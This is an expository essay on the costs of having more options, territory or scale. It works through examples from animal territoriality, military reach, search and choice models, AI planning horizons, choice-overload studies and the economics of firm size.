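The energy budgets are good evidence that defending a territory takes energy and that birds respond to this, but they are less reliable for predicting territory size, because food isn't the only thing a territory is for. In Colorado in 1986, hummingbirds were rare and nectar was plentiful, yet males held larger territories than usual, apparently to improve their chances of finding a mate. Eberhard and Ewald (1994) describe two species of reef fish that shrank their territories when researchers added competitors, but not when researchers changed the food supply. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* reports that few hummingbird studies have measured how much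 of the food in a territory the owner keeps for itself.

### Strength falls with distance

States also have to hold the territory they have, and distant territory usually takes more effort to hold. The economist Kenneth Boulding described this in 1962 as the loss of strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) reproduces his diagram of two countries on a straight line, with the strength of each falling with distance from home. Logistics in War's *The furthest the weakest how logistics creates national power* (2018) explains that longer supply lines reduce the strength a country can put into the field.

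Suppose (the numbers are invented) that country A has a strength of 100 at home and country B, 1,000 kilometres away, has 60. Each loses 5 for every 100 kilometres its forces travel. The two are equal 900 kilometres from A and 100 kilometres from B, where each has a strength of 55. A is far stronger overall but can't overpower B on B's home ground, where A has 50 against B's 60. If better transport halved A's losses, A would arrive with 75 and could overpower B.

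Because of the gradient, each province further out takes more troops and supplies to hold. Even if every province is equally valuable, the marginal cost of expanding rises until it meets the marginal benefit, which gives the state a stopping point. The same example shows that this limit depends on technology. The example also treats B's strength as fixed, although a real neighbour might arm itself or find allies as A grew.

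### Mistaking a stopping point for harm

In the sunbird research, territory owners were better off with more nectar. A sunbird needs less than two hours of foraging a day when each flower holds 4.4 microlitres, compared with nearly eight hours when each holds one. Once nectar was plentiful, chasing intruders was no longer worth the effort, but the birds could stop doing it at any time.

People make the same mistake about firms and governments when they treat a decision not to acquire more as evidence that existing holdings are doing harm. A company may turn down a second warehouse because it already has all the space it can use, and a state may leave a distant province alone because a garrison there would cost too much.

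The oil traders, by contrast, couldn't cheaply get rid of what they held. They had bought contracts expecting to sell them before delivery, and the cost of holding them to the end hardly mattered until buyers became hard to find.

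## The cost of attention and of choosing among more options

Extra options don't need to be stored or guarded, but they can make choosing harder. People who read long menus in a hurry, for example, sometimes order the wrong thing. The proof that extra options can't hurt assumes that the agent finds its best option without effort or error. A real agent may have to spend effort examining each option, may mistake a bad option for a good one, and may misjudge where its plans will lead.

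### Looking at options one at a time

Suppose each option is worth some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the agent can find out what an option is worth only by inspecting it at a cost of c. If it inspects n options and takes the best, it ends up on average with

n/(n + 1) − cn.

The first term is the average of the highest of n random draws. The nth inspection raises this term by 1/(n(n + 1)), so each inspection adds less than the one before. If c is 0.01, the ninth inspection is worth making because it adds 0.011, but the tenth is not because it adds only 0.009.

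| Options inspected | Average value of the best | Cost of inspecting | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

An agent that has to inspect 50 options does slightly worse than one that takes the first option it sees. But having 50 options doesn't harm an agent that can stop after nine, because the options all look the same before inspection, so it can pick any nine and ignore the rest. The harm comes from being unable to stop, as when a rule requires an official to evaluate every bid for a contract.

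The agent can do better still by stopping as soon as it finds something good enough. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, as opposed to searching for the best option. If the agent already has an option worth r, one more inspection improves on it by (1 − r)²/2 on average. It should stop when this is no more than c, which means accepting the first option worth at least

r = 1 − √(2c),

or about 0.86 when c is 0.01. With plenty of options available, an agent that follows this rule inspects about seven of them on average and is left with 0.86 after costs, compared with 0.81 for an agent that always inspects nine. A satisficing agent would rather have 50 options than five, since with five it might run out before finding a good one.

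In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) describe satisficing as a search of this kind. In their example, an agent draws numbers from 1 to 10, with high numbers rare, and keeps the largest. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, the agent does best by stopping after 35 draws.

Working out when to stop also takes effort. An agent could try to maximize the value of its choice minus the effort of choosing, but Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) argue in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that this is a new and typically harder optimization problem. Solving it takes effort too, which the agent would have to weigh in turn, and so on without end. The agent in their model doesn't make this calculation. It searches until its time or energy runs out, and only an outside observer sees its behaviour as a trade-off between value and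 effort.

Reading more evidence can also leave an agent worse off. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) imagine an agent that has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1. It receives a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong, but each one it reads slightly reduces its payoff. For example, suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, a correct guess is worth 1 and reading a signal subtracts 0.02. Going with the majority of five signals gives the right answer 84% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.74. Reading 50 signals would make the agent almost certain of the answer but reduce its average payoff to about zero.

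This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers only free information. An agent that can stop after five signals isn't harmed by having more available. But its conclusions depend on which evidence comes first, and Halpern and colleagues use this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can even read the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one stops before reaching the evidence that favors the other side.

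Halpern and colleagues also note that a more powerful computer has value in their model. In the search example, if each inspection lowers the payoff by 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the best number of options to inspect rises from nine to 99. An agent that had to inspect all 50 options would then be left with 0.975, so the requirement would no longer be a burden.

### Picking the wrong option

An agent that pays nothing to look at its options may still confuse them. A common model of this assumes that the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to

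exp(β × value of the option).

The number β measures the agent's precision. When β is zero the agent picks at random, and when β is large it picks the best option almost every time. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) explains the formula as a result of random errors in judgment. People misjudge each option's value by a random amount, then choose the one that looks best to them. The formula follows if the errors have a particular statistical distribution.

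Suppose one option is worth 10 and all the others are worth nothing. The table shows what the agent gets on average.

| Worthless options added | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 5.97 | 9.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 9.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 6.88 |

With 100 worthless options, the less precise agent loses 40% of the value it would get without them, and the more precise agent loses 0.5%. Each worthless option has only a tiny chance of looking better than the good one, but those chances add up. The agent loses half the value once the number of worthless options reaches exp(10β), which is about 148 for the less precise agent and 22,000 for the other. Doubling the precision therefore squares the number of worthless options needed to halve the agent's value.

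The comparison assumes that an agent stays equally precise however many options it has. Manski and Sheshinski think precision may well fall as the menu gets longer, because judging each option takes effort. If an agent's precision, β, is 1 with a short menu but 0.5 with 101 options, its average result falls to 5.97.

The agent in this example can't simply ignore the worthless options, because it is bad at telling them from good ones. Someone else might shorten the menu for it, but Manski and Sheshinski show that this is hard to do well for a group of people who want different things. Removing an option helps those who like it least, hurts those who like it best, and can do either to people in between. To choose the best menu, a planner would need to know what people want and how often they choose wrongly, and planners rarely know either.

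### What the agent already knows

The agent in the table treats all 101 options alike before it starts to judge them. Most people don't shop this way. Someone who has bought the same coffee for years can walk past 100 other brands without comparing them.

Ortega and Braun's model includes this kind of knowledge. It gives every option x a prior Q(x), the probability that the agent would choose x before thinking about the decision at hand. Thinking changes Q into a new set of probabilities P, and the agent chooses P to maximize

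average value − (1/β) × Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The sum measures how far P has moved from Q, so the second term is a charge for changing one's mind. A precise agent has a high β and pays little for each change. The solution is

P(x) proportional to Q(x) × exp(β × value of x).

If the prior is the same for every option, this is the noisy rule from the table. But suppose experience has taught the agent to pick the good option half the time without thinking, and the 100 worthless options share the other half. With its precision β still at 0.5, the agent now picks the good option 99.3% of the time and averages 9.93, up from 5.97.

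Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to make such a choice. The agent draws an option at random according to Q and accepts it with a probability that depends on its value. If it rejects it, it draws again. In the example, the agent always accepts an option worth 10 and accepts a worthless one 0.7% of the time. It needs two draws on average with the informed prior and about 60 with a uniform prior.

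Under this procedure, dividing the options more finely adds no effort. Suppose a shop replaces one brand of bad coffee with 20 versions in different packets. If the agent would have considered the brand 1% of the time, and the 20 versions share that 1%, it needs as many draws as before. Ortega and colleagues prove this for any subdivision in which the original option's value properly summarizes the values of its parts. In a simulation with a million options, the agent's performance depended on how good and bad options were distributed, and the number of options had no effect of its own.

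This is consistent with the noisy-choice example, in which each new option takes an equal share of the agent's attention. The harm depends on how much prior probability the new options take up. Variants of a familiar option may only share the probability that the original already had. An agent that suddenly receives 40 unfamiliar tools isn't protected in this way, because its prior is close to uniform. The prior can also be wrong, and an agent that almost never considers the best option will take a long time to find it.

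### Planning further ahead

An agent that can plan 100 steps ahead can do everything that an agent planning five steps ahead can do, and more. If both have an accurate model of the world, the one that plans further ahead should do at least as well. But agents usually have to learn how the world works from limited experience, and errors in what they have learned can do more harm when the plan is longer.

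For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or try a five-step plan that yields 1.5 if every step succeeds. From a few lucky trials, it has concluded that each step succeeds 95% of the time. The plan therefore seems worth 1.5 × 0.95⁵, or 1.16, so the agent chooses it. If the true rate is 70%, the plan is worth only 0.25. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have taken the reward of 1.

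The agent's errors could equally have made the long course look worse than it was. But an agent that picks, from many plans, the one with the highest predicted reward will tend to pick one its model overrates. The further ahead it looks, the more plans can rank first because of an error.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows how the set of policies an agent might choose depends on how far ahead it looks. A discount factor γ sets this horizon by making later rewards count for less. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, and 0.5 to about two. When γ is zero, the agent takes the largest immediate reward in each situation, so barring ties only one policy can come out best, whatever the agent believes about the consequences. As γ rises, the set of policies that could come out best under some belief about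 the world never shrinks. With ten situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible policies, and at least 256 of them could come out best if the horizon is long enough.

Statisticians call this problem overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as real patterns. Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on an agent's loss that has two parts. The part due to shortsightedness falls to zero as γ approaches the value that reflects the agent's true goals. The part due to the faulty model grows with γ, but for a given γ it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation, so halving it takes four times as much data. The best γ usually lies between the extremes and rises as the agent gathers data.

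They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten situations and two actions. The agents were scored with a γ of 0.99 but could plan with a lower one. Agents that learned from 5 to 50 short runs did best on average with a γ below 0.65, which corresponds to looking less than three steps ahead. In a related test, as the planning γ increased, plans kept improving according to the agent's own model, but their real results first improved and then got worse.

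In a further experiment, the agent had an accurate simulator but too little computing power to search it fully. It planned by sampling 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures at a time. An intermediate planning depth worked best in each case, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. So extra computing power was useful, and it made looking further ahead worthwhile.

Recent AI systems show the same pattern when they plan with learned world models, which are neural networks that predict the results of actions. *ProWorld* (2026) reports that one planner succeeded 66% of the time when it looked 3 steps ahead, 78% at 5 steps, 74% at 10 and 60% at 20. *Certified World Models* (2026) estimates how many steps ahead a model's predictions stay within a set margin of error. For one model, the estimate was 82 steps. Planning with that model worked best at 41 steps and failed completely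 at 164 or more.

But a short horizon can also make planning worse. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a test in which a planner ranked an expert's sequence of actions against 100 random ones, with the goal 20 steps away. When the planner simulated only five steps, roughly a third of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. When it simulated all 20, the expert's sequence came first every time.

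An agent that can plan 20 steps ahead can also plan only five, so the ability does no harm if the agent can tell when to plan less far ahead. Jiang and colleagues found a way to learn this that takes fairly little computation. The agent holds out some of its data, uses the rest to make plans with several values of γ, and checks which plans do best on the held-out data. In their experiments, this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data. The method is less reliable when data is very scarce, because the held-out data then also represents the world poorly.

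### Choice overload in people

Choice overload is psychologists' term for cases in which people with more options are less satisfied with what they choose, or less likely to choose anything. The best-known evidence is a study that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. In an upscale grocery store, they set up a tasting table with either 24 jams or six, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. According to the business magazine strategy+business, 3% of those who stopped at the large display went on to buy a jar, compared with 30% at the small one. The large display attracted more people, but shoppers who saw the small one were still more than six times as likely to buy.

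The shoppers could have ignored most of the 24 jams, tasted two and bought the better one. But they couldn't have recreated the small display, because they didn't know which six jams the researchers would have picked. Both groups took their jars from the ordinary jam aisle, so they chose from the same shelf. They differed in which display they had seen earlier, and *strategy+business* reports that the large one left people unsure of what they liked.

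It is less clear that the large display left anyone worse off. A shopper who didn't buy jam kept the money and may not have needed jam. Manski and Sheshinski complain more broadly that behavioural economists have done far more to show that people choose imperfectly than to measure how much they lose by it.

Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Can there ever be too many options?* (Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was virtually zero, but results varied considerably between experiments. The researchers found several conditions that might be necessary for choice overload but none that reliably produced it. They looked for such conditions directly in *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd), using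 three studies with 598 people. Participants chose among restaurants, charities and music downloads (Jarrett, 2009, *Is less always more?*). Of the explanations the researchers tested, only having to justify one's choice made a clear difference.

The results varied so much that the average of zero probably reflects extra options helping some people and hurting others. Science 2.0's *too many choices not so fast psychologists say* reports that in the 2010 analysis more options tended to be better for people who already had clear preferences, especially when choosing food. Ortega and Braun's model would predict this, since someone with a strong prior can go straight to what they like, while someone who has no idea what they want has to compare everything.

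Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results covering 7,202 people in 2015 and reached a less sceptical conclusion. They found that four things affect whether more options cause overload: how complex the options are, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they intend to choose or only to browse. Once they took these into account, larger assortments had a significant effect on overload. The two analyses differ less than they seem to, because neither supports a general rule that 24 options are worse than six, and both leave room for overload among people who don't know what they want.

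In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024) looked for the number of options at which satisfaction peaks. They showed 240 students pictures of 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 ceramic mugs, with 40 students in each group. They report that satisfaction rose with the number of mugs and then fell. Some of this may be due to differences between the groups, since 72.5% of the students who saw four mugs were aged 18 to 23, compared with 22.5% of those who saw 24 mugs. Nobody bought a mug or took one home. The researchers measured satisfaction by asking students whether they would have chosen their top-ranked mug if they were buying one, which is closer to a measure of confidence than of how good the mug was.

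The students also had to consider every mug, because the researchers asked them to rate and rank the whole set. That makes them like the agent that has to inspect all 50 options, whereas a shopper could stop at the first mug they liked.

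## Why organizations become harder to run as they grow

Someone with too many options to consider alone can pay other people to consider some of them. A courier with three vans can plan every route, but a company with 3,000 vans needs dispatchers, and managers to supervise them. Delegation lets the company run far more vans than one person could track, but it also brings coordination costs and agency costs. Coordination costs are the time, communication and errors involved in getting people to work together. Agency costs are the losses that arise when people acting for someone else have goals or information of their own.

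In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when prices can coordinate people without anyone in charge. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

Coase suggested that these savings don't lead to one giant firm producing everything because each extra transaction becomes harder to organize as a firm grows, and because the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to use its resources. The firm stops growing when organizing one more transaction costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. This is the same rule by which the courier should stop at three vans, applied to transactions instead of vans.

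Coase expected these costs to rise faster when a firm's activities were far apart or very different. He therefore thought the telephone would tend to make firms larger, since it made managing at a distance less costly. But he added in a footnote that it would make them smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets by more than the cost of managing.

Coase didn't explain why the cost of organizing should keep rising with size. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, note that he still considered this unexplained in 1988.

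### How much of an instruction survives

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson proposed an explanation that doesn't assume anyone is lazy or dishonest. In his model, a manager can supervise at most s people, a limit called the span of control. A firm that wants more workers has to add layers of managers. With a span of five, two layers allow for five production workers and three layers allow for 25. In general, n layers allow for sⁿ⁻¹.

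A subordinate carries out only a fraction of what a superior intended. If this fraction, a, is the same at every level, the share of the top manager's intentions that reaches the production workers is

aⁿ⁻¹,

because n layers have n − 1 handovers between them. At 90% per handover, 81% survives in a firm with three layers. After five handovers, in a firm with six layers, 59% survives.

Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, describe one in which 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and ended up with a recognizable cat. Information passed up a firm gets distorted in the same way, so the top manager bases instructions on a less accurate picture.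 A manager who is already fully occupied can learn about a new department only by giving up some detail about the old ones.

The table illustrates the model with invented numbers. Production workers earn $100 a day, and each manager earns one and a half times as much as a person one layer below. A worker who did exactly what the top manager intended would produce one unit a day, which sells for $250.

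| Layers | Production workers | Intentions that survive | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 90% | $475 |
| 4 | 125 | 73% | $5,069 |
| 5 | 625 | 66% | $13,447 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 59% | $15,217 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 53% | −$155,713 |

The firm stays profitable up to six layers. Adding a seventh multiplies the number of production workers by five but output by only 4.5, and the wage bill exceeds revenue. Managers' salaries alone wouldn't cause this loss. If no intentions were lost between layers, wages would level off at about $143 per unit as layers were added, and the firm could keep growing at a profit.

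The limit depends heavily on how well people communicate. If each handover preserved 95% of intentions instead of 90%, the best number of layers would rise from six to 11, and the firm would have nearly ten million production workers. No real firm could sell that much without lowering its price, so demand would limit its size before communication did.

A firm can also have fewer layers if each manager supervises more people. If each manager supervises ten people, a firm with 100 workers needs three layers, compared with four if each supervises five. But a manager with ten subordinates has less time for each, so more may be lost at each handover.

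Managers can correct some errors, for example by asking people to repeat instructions back or by visiting the factory floor. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller included effective monitoring in their own model and found that organizations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result because no copy can be more faithful than its original. Their objection seems hasty, since a manager who still has the original can compare it with the copy and fix the differences, though checking takes time.

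Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that every organization eventually becomes impossible to control. They simulated a boss with an honest subordinate. When the boss is badly informed, she asks the wrong questions and gets even worse information back. Control collapsed in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods each. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and control did not collapse. It collapsed only after they made the answers deteriorate faster than that, so their claim that collapse is inevitable depends heavily on this assumption.

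### What subordinates know and managers don't

In Williamson's model, subordinates do their best with what they are told. But people often know more about their own work than their managers do, and they can profit from hiding what they know. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) models a firm whose owner knows less than its managers about what the firm can do. The managers can use this knowledge to earn a rent, a payment above the least they would have accepted. The owner can recover part of this rent by paying them less than their extra work is worth, but then the firm operates inefficiently.

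An example shows why layers make this worse. Suppose a job is worth $100 to the owner and costs the worker between $0 and $100 in effort, with every amount equally likely. Only the worker knows the cost. The job is always worth doing, but an owner who offered $100 every time would keep nothing. The owner does best by offering $50, which the worker accepts half the time, and makes an average of $25 per job offered.

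Now suppose the owner pays a manager for each finished job, and the manager hires the worker. The owner still does best by offering $50, but the manager wants to keep some of it and offers the worker only $25. The worker now accepts one job in four, and the owner's average gain falls to $12.50. With a second manager in between, the worker accepts only one job in eight.

Nobody in this example misunderstood anything or made a mistake. McAfee and McMillan (1995) conclude that a firm with a long hierarchy may be unable to survive in a competitive industry, because hierarchies need rents to function.

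The owner can sometimes avoid this loss, however. An owner who could see what the manager offered the worker could insist on better terms. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of this research, describes conditions under which an owner loses nothing by delegating, even in a hierarchy with many layers. The owner must be able to monitor costs further down, managers must not mind risk, and nobody may collude. These conditions are demanding, but differences in information don't always limit a firm's size.

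The need to supervise people who would rather not work doesn't necessarily limit an organization's size either. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed this in 1978 with a model in which supervisors also need supervising. In an invented example, an owner can supervise five workers, each of whom brings in $250 a day and costs $170, for a profit of $400. The owner then has each of them supervise five new workers. The 25 new workers bring in $6,250, all 30 employees cost $5,100, and profit rises to $1,150. Another layer raises it to $4,900. The owner can keep adding layers because each supervisor is checked on as often as the original workers were and works just as hard.

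Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report honestly. If a worker can bribe a supervisor to hide evidence, the owner has to reward the supervisor for revealing it. Mookherjee thinks collusion is probably an important reason why larger organizations tend to be less productive, but notes that economists still lack a workable model in which it determines a firm's size.

Rasmusen and Zenger give a more direct reason why size matters when an owner can see only a team's total output. Suppose each member's output varies by chance with a standard deviation of one unit, and a shirker produces two units less than the others. If the owner penalizes the whole team whenever output is more than two units below what it should be, the owner catches a lone shirker half the time. A team of four in which everyone works hard is still penalized 16% of the time because of bad luck. For a team of 100 the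 figure is 42%, because one person's shirking is small compared with the random variation in the team's total output.

Dividing the large team into small ones would solve the problem only if the owner could measure what each small team produced. The difficulty therefore depends on the kind of work. Friedman observes in *Postscript to Coase* that managers can easily watch people on an assembly line but have more trouble judging the efforts of lawyers or teachers, so we should expect smaller firms in law and teaching.

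### More people, more links

People also have to communicate with colleagues at their own level. Among n people there are

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950. If every pair has to keep in touch, ten times as many people have to maintain 110 times as many links.

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." This became known as Brooks's law. New programmers need training from people who would otherwise be writing the software, someone has to divide up the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to talk to.

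According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later, though Brooks himself called this an outrageous oversimplification. Suppose three programmers have work left that would take one person six months, so together they would finish in two. Their manager adds two newcomers, and one of the three spends two months training them. Meanwhile the other two do four months' worth of work, and then all five share the remaining two months' worth, finishing after 2.4 months in total. But if there had been 12 months' worth of work left, adding the newcomers would have cut the time from four months to 3.6.

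Some tasks can't be shared out at all. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence, N processors can do it at most

N/(1 + s(N − 1))

times as fast as one. This is Amdahl's law. When s is 0.05, even an unlimited number of processors can't do the job more than 20 times as fast. Each extra processor helps less than the one before, but none of them does any harm.

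The universal scalability law, due to the computer performance analyst Neil Gunther, adds a cost for every pair that has to coordinate:

N/(1 + s(N − 1) + kN(N − 1)).

The number k measures how much coordination between each pair of workers slows everyone down. The table applies both laws to a team of workers, with s = 0.05 and k = 0.001. Output is in multiples of what one worker produces alone.

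| Workers | Pairs | Output under Amdahl's law | Output with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 45 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 465 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16.8 | 6.3 |

With coordination costs, output peaks at about 31 workers and then falls. At 950 workers, the team would produce no more than one person working alone. An employer who had to pay the workers would stop hiring well before the peak, at 15 workers if each were paid a fifth of what one person could produce alone.

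These values of s and k are only for illustration, and analysts normally estimate them from measurements of a particular system. The formula also assumes that everyone deals with everyone else, which most organizations try to avoid. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to people outside their team, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495. But a message between workers in different teams now goes through both leaders, and if 90% of it survives each of the three handovers, only about 73% arrives. It is hard for an organization to reduce both links and handovers, because reducing one tends to increase the other.

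As with the courier's surplus vans, the extra workers do harm only while the team can't leave them out.

### Why a large firm can't simply leave its parts alone

Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, asks why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. Suppose a carmaker buys the company that supplies its brakes. It tells the supplier to carry on as before, except when head office sees a clear gain from stepping in. The combined firm then does better than the two separate companies on those occasions and equally well the rest of the time. Williamson calls this selective intervention. Foss (2006) explains in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* that if it worked, a single firm would end up organizing all economic activity.

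The carmaker keeps every option the two companies had and gains the option to intervene, so the argument has the same form as the proof that extra options can't hurt an ideal agent. That proof depends on free disposal, which means the agent can set aside any resource without loss. Here the resource is authority, and Williamson answers that the carmaker can't set it aside, because the takeover changes how people behave even when head office does nothing.

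One reason is that the takeover weakens incentives. An independent supplier owns its machines and keeps its profits. If the carmaker lets the supplier's manager keep the division's profits after the takeover, the manager can increase them by neglecting machines that now belong to the carmaker. Head office also controls the accounts, so it can reduce those profits by lowering the price it pays for brakes or charging the division a larger share of the company's overheads.

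Suppose an improvement would cost the manager $20,000 and raise the division's profits by $30,000. An independent owner would make it, but a manager who expects head office to take half the increase would not, because he or she would get back only $15,000. The company forgoes a net gain of $10,000 even though head office has not yet intervened.

Firms usually respond by relying less on profit shares and more on salaries and supervision, which adds bureaucracy. Williamson mentions an exception in which General Motors made an unusual effort to preserve strong incentives when it bought EDS, a computer services company. This led to a long series of disputes, partly because EDS was unhappy with the prices General Motors proposed to pay for its services.

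Head office could promise not to interfere without good reason, but it would struggle to make anyone believe the promise. Williamson compares this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. If Odysseus had told the crew to untie him when the ship was in danger, they would not have known whether to believe his warnings, because he knew the sea better than they did. He could have let a deputy decide, but then the ship would have lost the benefit of his judgment, and the deputy might have had other aims.

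A division generally can't sue its own head office for breaking an agreement, as a separate company could. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, describes the head office's inability to make a believable promise as Williamson's preferred explanation for the limits of firms. Klein himself favors an argument from the economist Ludwig von Mises about economic calculation, which says that a firm that replaces too many markets loses the prices it needs to value its resources.

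Managers who like power may also keep too many decisions for themselves. In Dessein and Holden's (2021) model of this problem, the best response is to have smaller firms with fewer layers, so that people who know the local situation make the decisions.

Lobbying also makes large organizations harder to run. When head office can move money and staff between divisions, division managers have a reason to spend time trying to influence its decisions. Managers of independent companies don't have this reason because they share no boss. Economists call the resulting waste "influence costs", a term that also covers the losses caused by rules that firms introduce to limit lobbying.

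Rasmusen and Zenger fairly object that neither lobbying nor weaker incentives explains why costs should increase with size. Both explain why a merger costs something, but not why a firm's tenth merger should cost more than its first. To explain the increase, we need something like Williamson's handovers or the growing number of links.

A company can get rid of unwanted authority over a division by selling the division. Shareholders might gain from the sale, but senior managers usually initiate the decision, and they may prefer to run a larger company. *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997), a review of this literature, reports the argument that managers become less accountable to shareholders as firms grow, and tend to put size ahead of profit. Free disposal can therefore fail even when someone is willing to buy the division.

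### Limited minds and conflicting interests

Some of these problems would remain even if everyone in an organization wanted the same thing. Instructions would still get garbled, and people would still spend time keeping one another informed. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* models an organization whose administrators have limited ability to process information. Letting them make decisions at lower levels allows the organization to grow larger, but not indefinitely, because delays add up and the top office eventually costs more to run than its work is worth. The best size is also smaller when the outside world changes faster.

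Other costs would remain even if everyone reasoned perfectly but still put their own interests first. The worker who turned down $25 had no trouble working out what to do, and an owner with unlimited intelligence might still not know how much effort the job would take. Shirking would also remain a problem when chance affects output and nobody can observe effort.

Selective intervention fails because people have limited foresight and are also inclined to take advantage of one another. Williamson argues that contracts would cause no trouble if either problem were absent. With unlimited foresight, the carmaker and the supplier could agree in advance on every case in which head office should step in. If neither would take advantage of the other, a promise would be enough.

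A reorganization sometimes reduces both kinds of cost. The historian Alfred Chandler described how large American companies had separate departments for functions such as manufacturing and sales, and their top executives became overwhelmed as the companies grew. From the 1920s, some companies divided themselves by product instead. Each division ran its own daily operations, while head office concentrated on long-term plans. Williamson thinks the main purpose was to relieve the executives' workload. The change also made executives less likely to favor one department over the company as a whole, because they no longer ran the departments themselves. However, as Mookherjee notes, the companies gave up some of the savings from keeping similar work together.

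## Whether large organizations in fact do worse

Theory gives good reasons to expect organizing to cost more as a firm grows. But large firms also have advantages, such as spreading the cost of a factory or a design over more customers, and theory can't determine which effect is bigger. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing firms and following them as they expand.

### Large American manufacturers

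Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tested Williamson's account on the 784 largest manufacturing companies in the United States in 1998, all with sales above $500 million. Accounts don't list the losses Williamson described, so Canbäck used stand-ins:

| Supposed problem of large firms | What Canbäck measured |
|---|---|
| Instructions and reports get distorted | Layers of management |
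| Executives lose touch with the market and their staff | Age of the company and its officers' length of service |
| Rewards are weak where individual contributions are hard to measure | Research spending as a share of sales |
| Employees feel alienated and want higher pay to stay | Labour cost per employee |

Older companies with long-serving officers grew more slowly. In the final model, from which Canbäck had removed several weak links, a rise of one standard deviation in executives' isolation went with a fall of about half a standard deviation in growth over five years. Profitability fell too, but that estimate was much less certain.

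The test that bears most directly on Williamson's model of handovers was inconclusive. Companies with more layers weren't reliably less profitable, and the number of layers by itself explained less than 2% of the variation in growth or profitability. This may be because large companies differ so little in how many layers they have. Those whose layers Canbäck could count had 7.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Canbäck also says it isn't clear why information should degrade more passing through a firm than over a similar distance through a market.

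A simpler possible explanation for the result on growth is that old companies tend to be in mature industries, where growth is slow however well a company is managed. Canbäck did not adjust for industry.

Canbäck estimated that without bureaucratic costs the 100 largest companies would have grown about 4 percentage points faster and been worth $5.4 trillion instead of $4.8 trillion. He calls this estimate crude. It also measures a cost only in the mildest sense, because it removes the drawbacks of size and keeps all the advantages, which no real company could do. When Canbäck counted both, they roughly cancelled out, and size had little overall correlation with performance.

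### Taxi fleets that added limousines

Following the same firms over time gets closer to comparing an agent with itself. Rawley (2010), in *Diversification, coordination costs, and organizational rigidity*, used census records of 560 American taxi fleets from 1992 and 1997. Local rules had kept taxis and limousines apart until the early 1990s, when states began to take over regulating limousines and many fleets started to run both. Taxi fares were regulated, so if two fleets in the same county had the same number of cabs, the one that took in more money had probably driven more miles with paying passengers.

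Fleets that later added limousines were about as productive as the others in 1992. By 1997, the productivity of their cabs had fallen by roughly 35% relative to fleets that kept to taxis. Managers told Rawley that this was partly because fleets steered the best rides towards limousines, taxi drivers picked up passengers who were waiting for a limousine, and managers spent more time on conflicts between the two groups of drivers.

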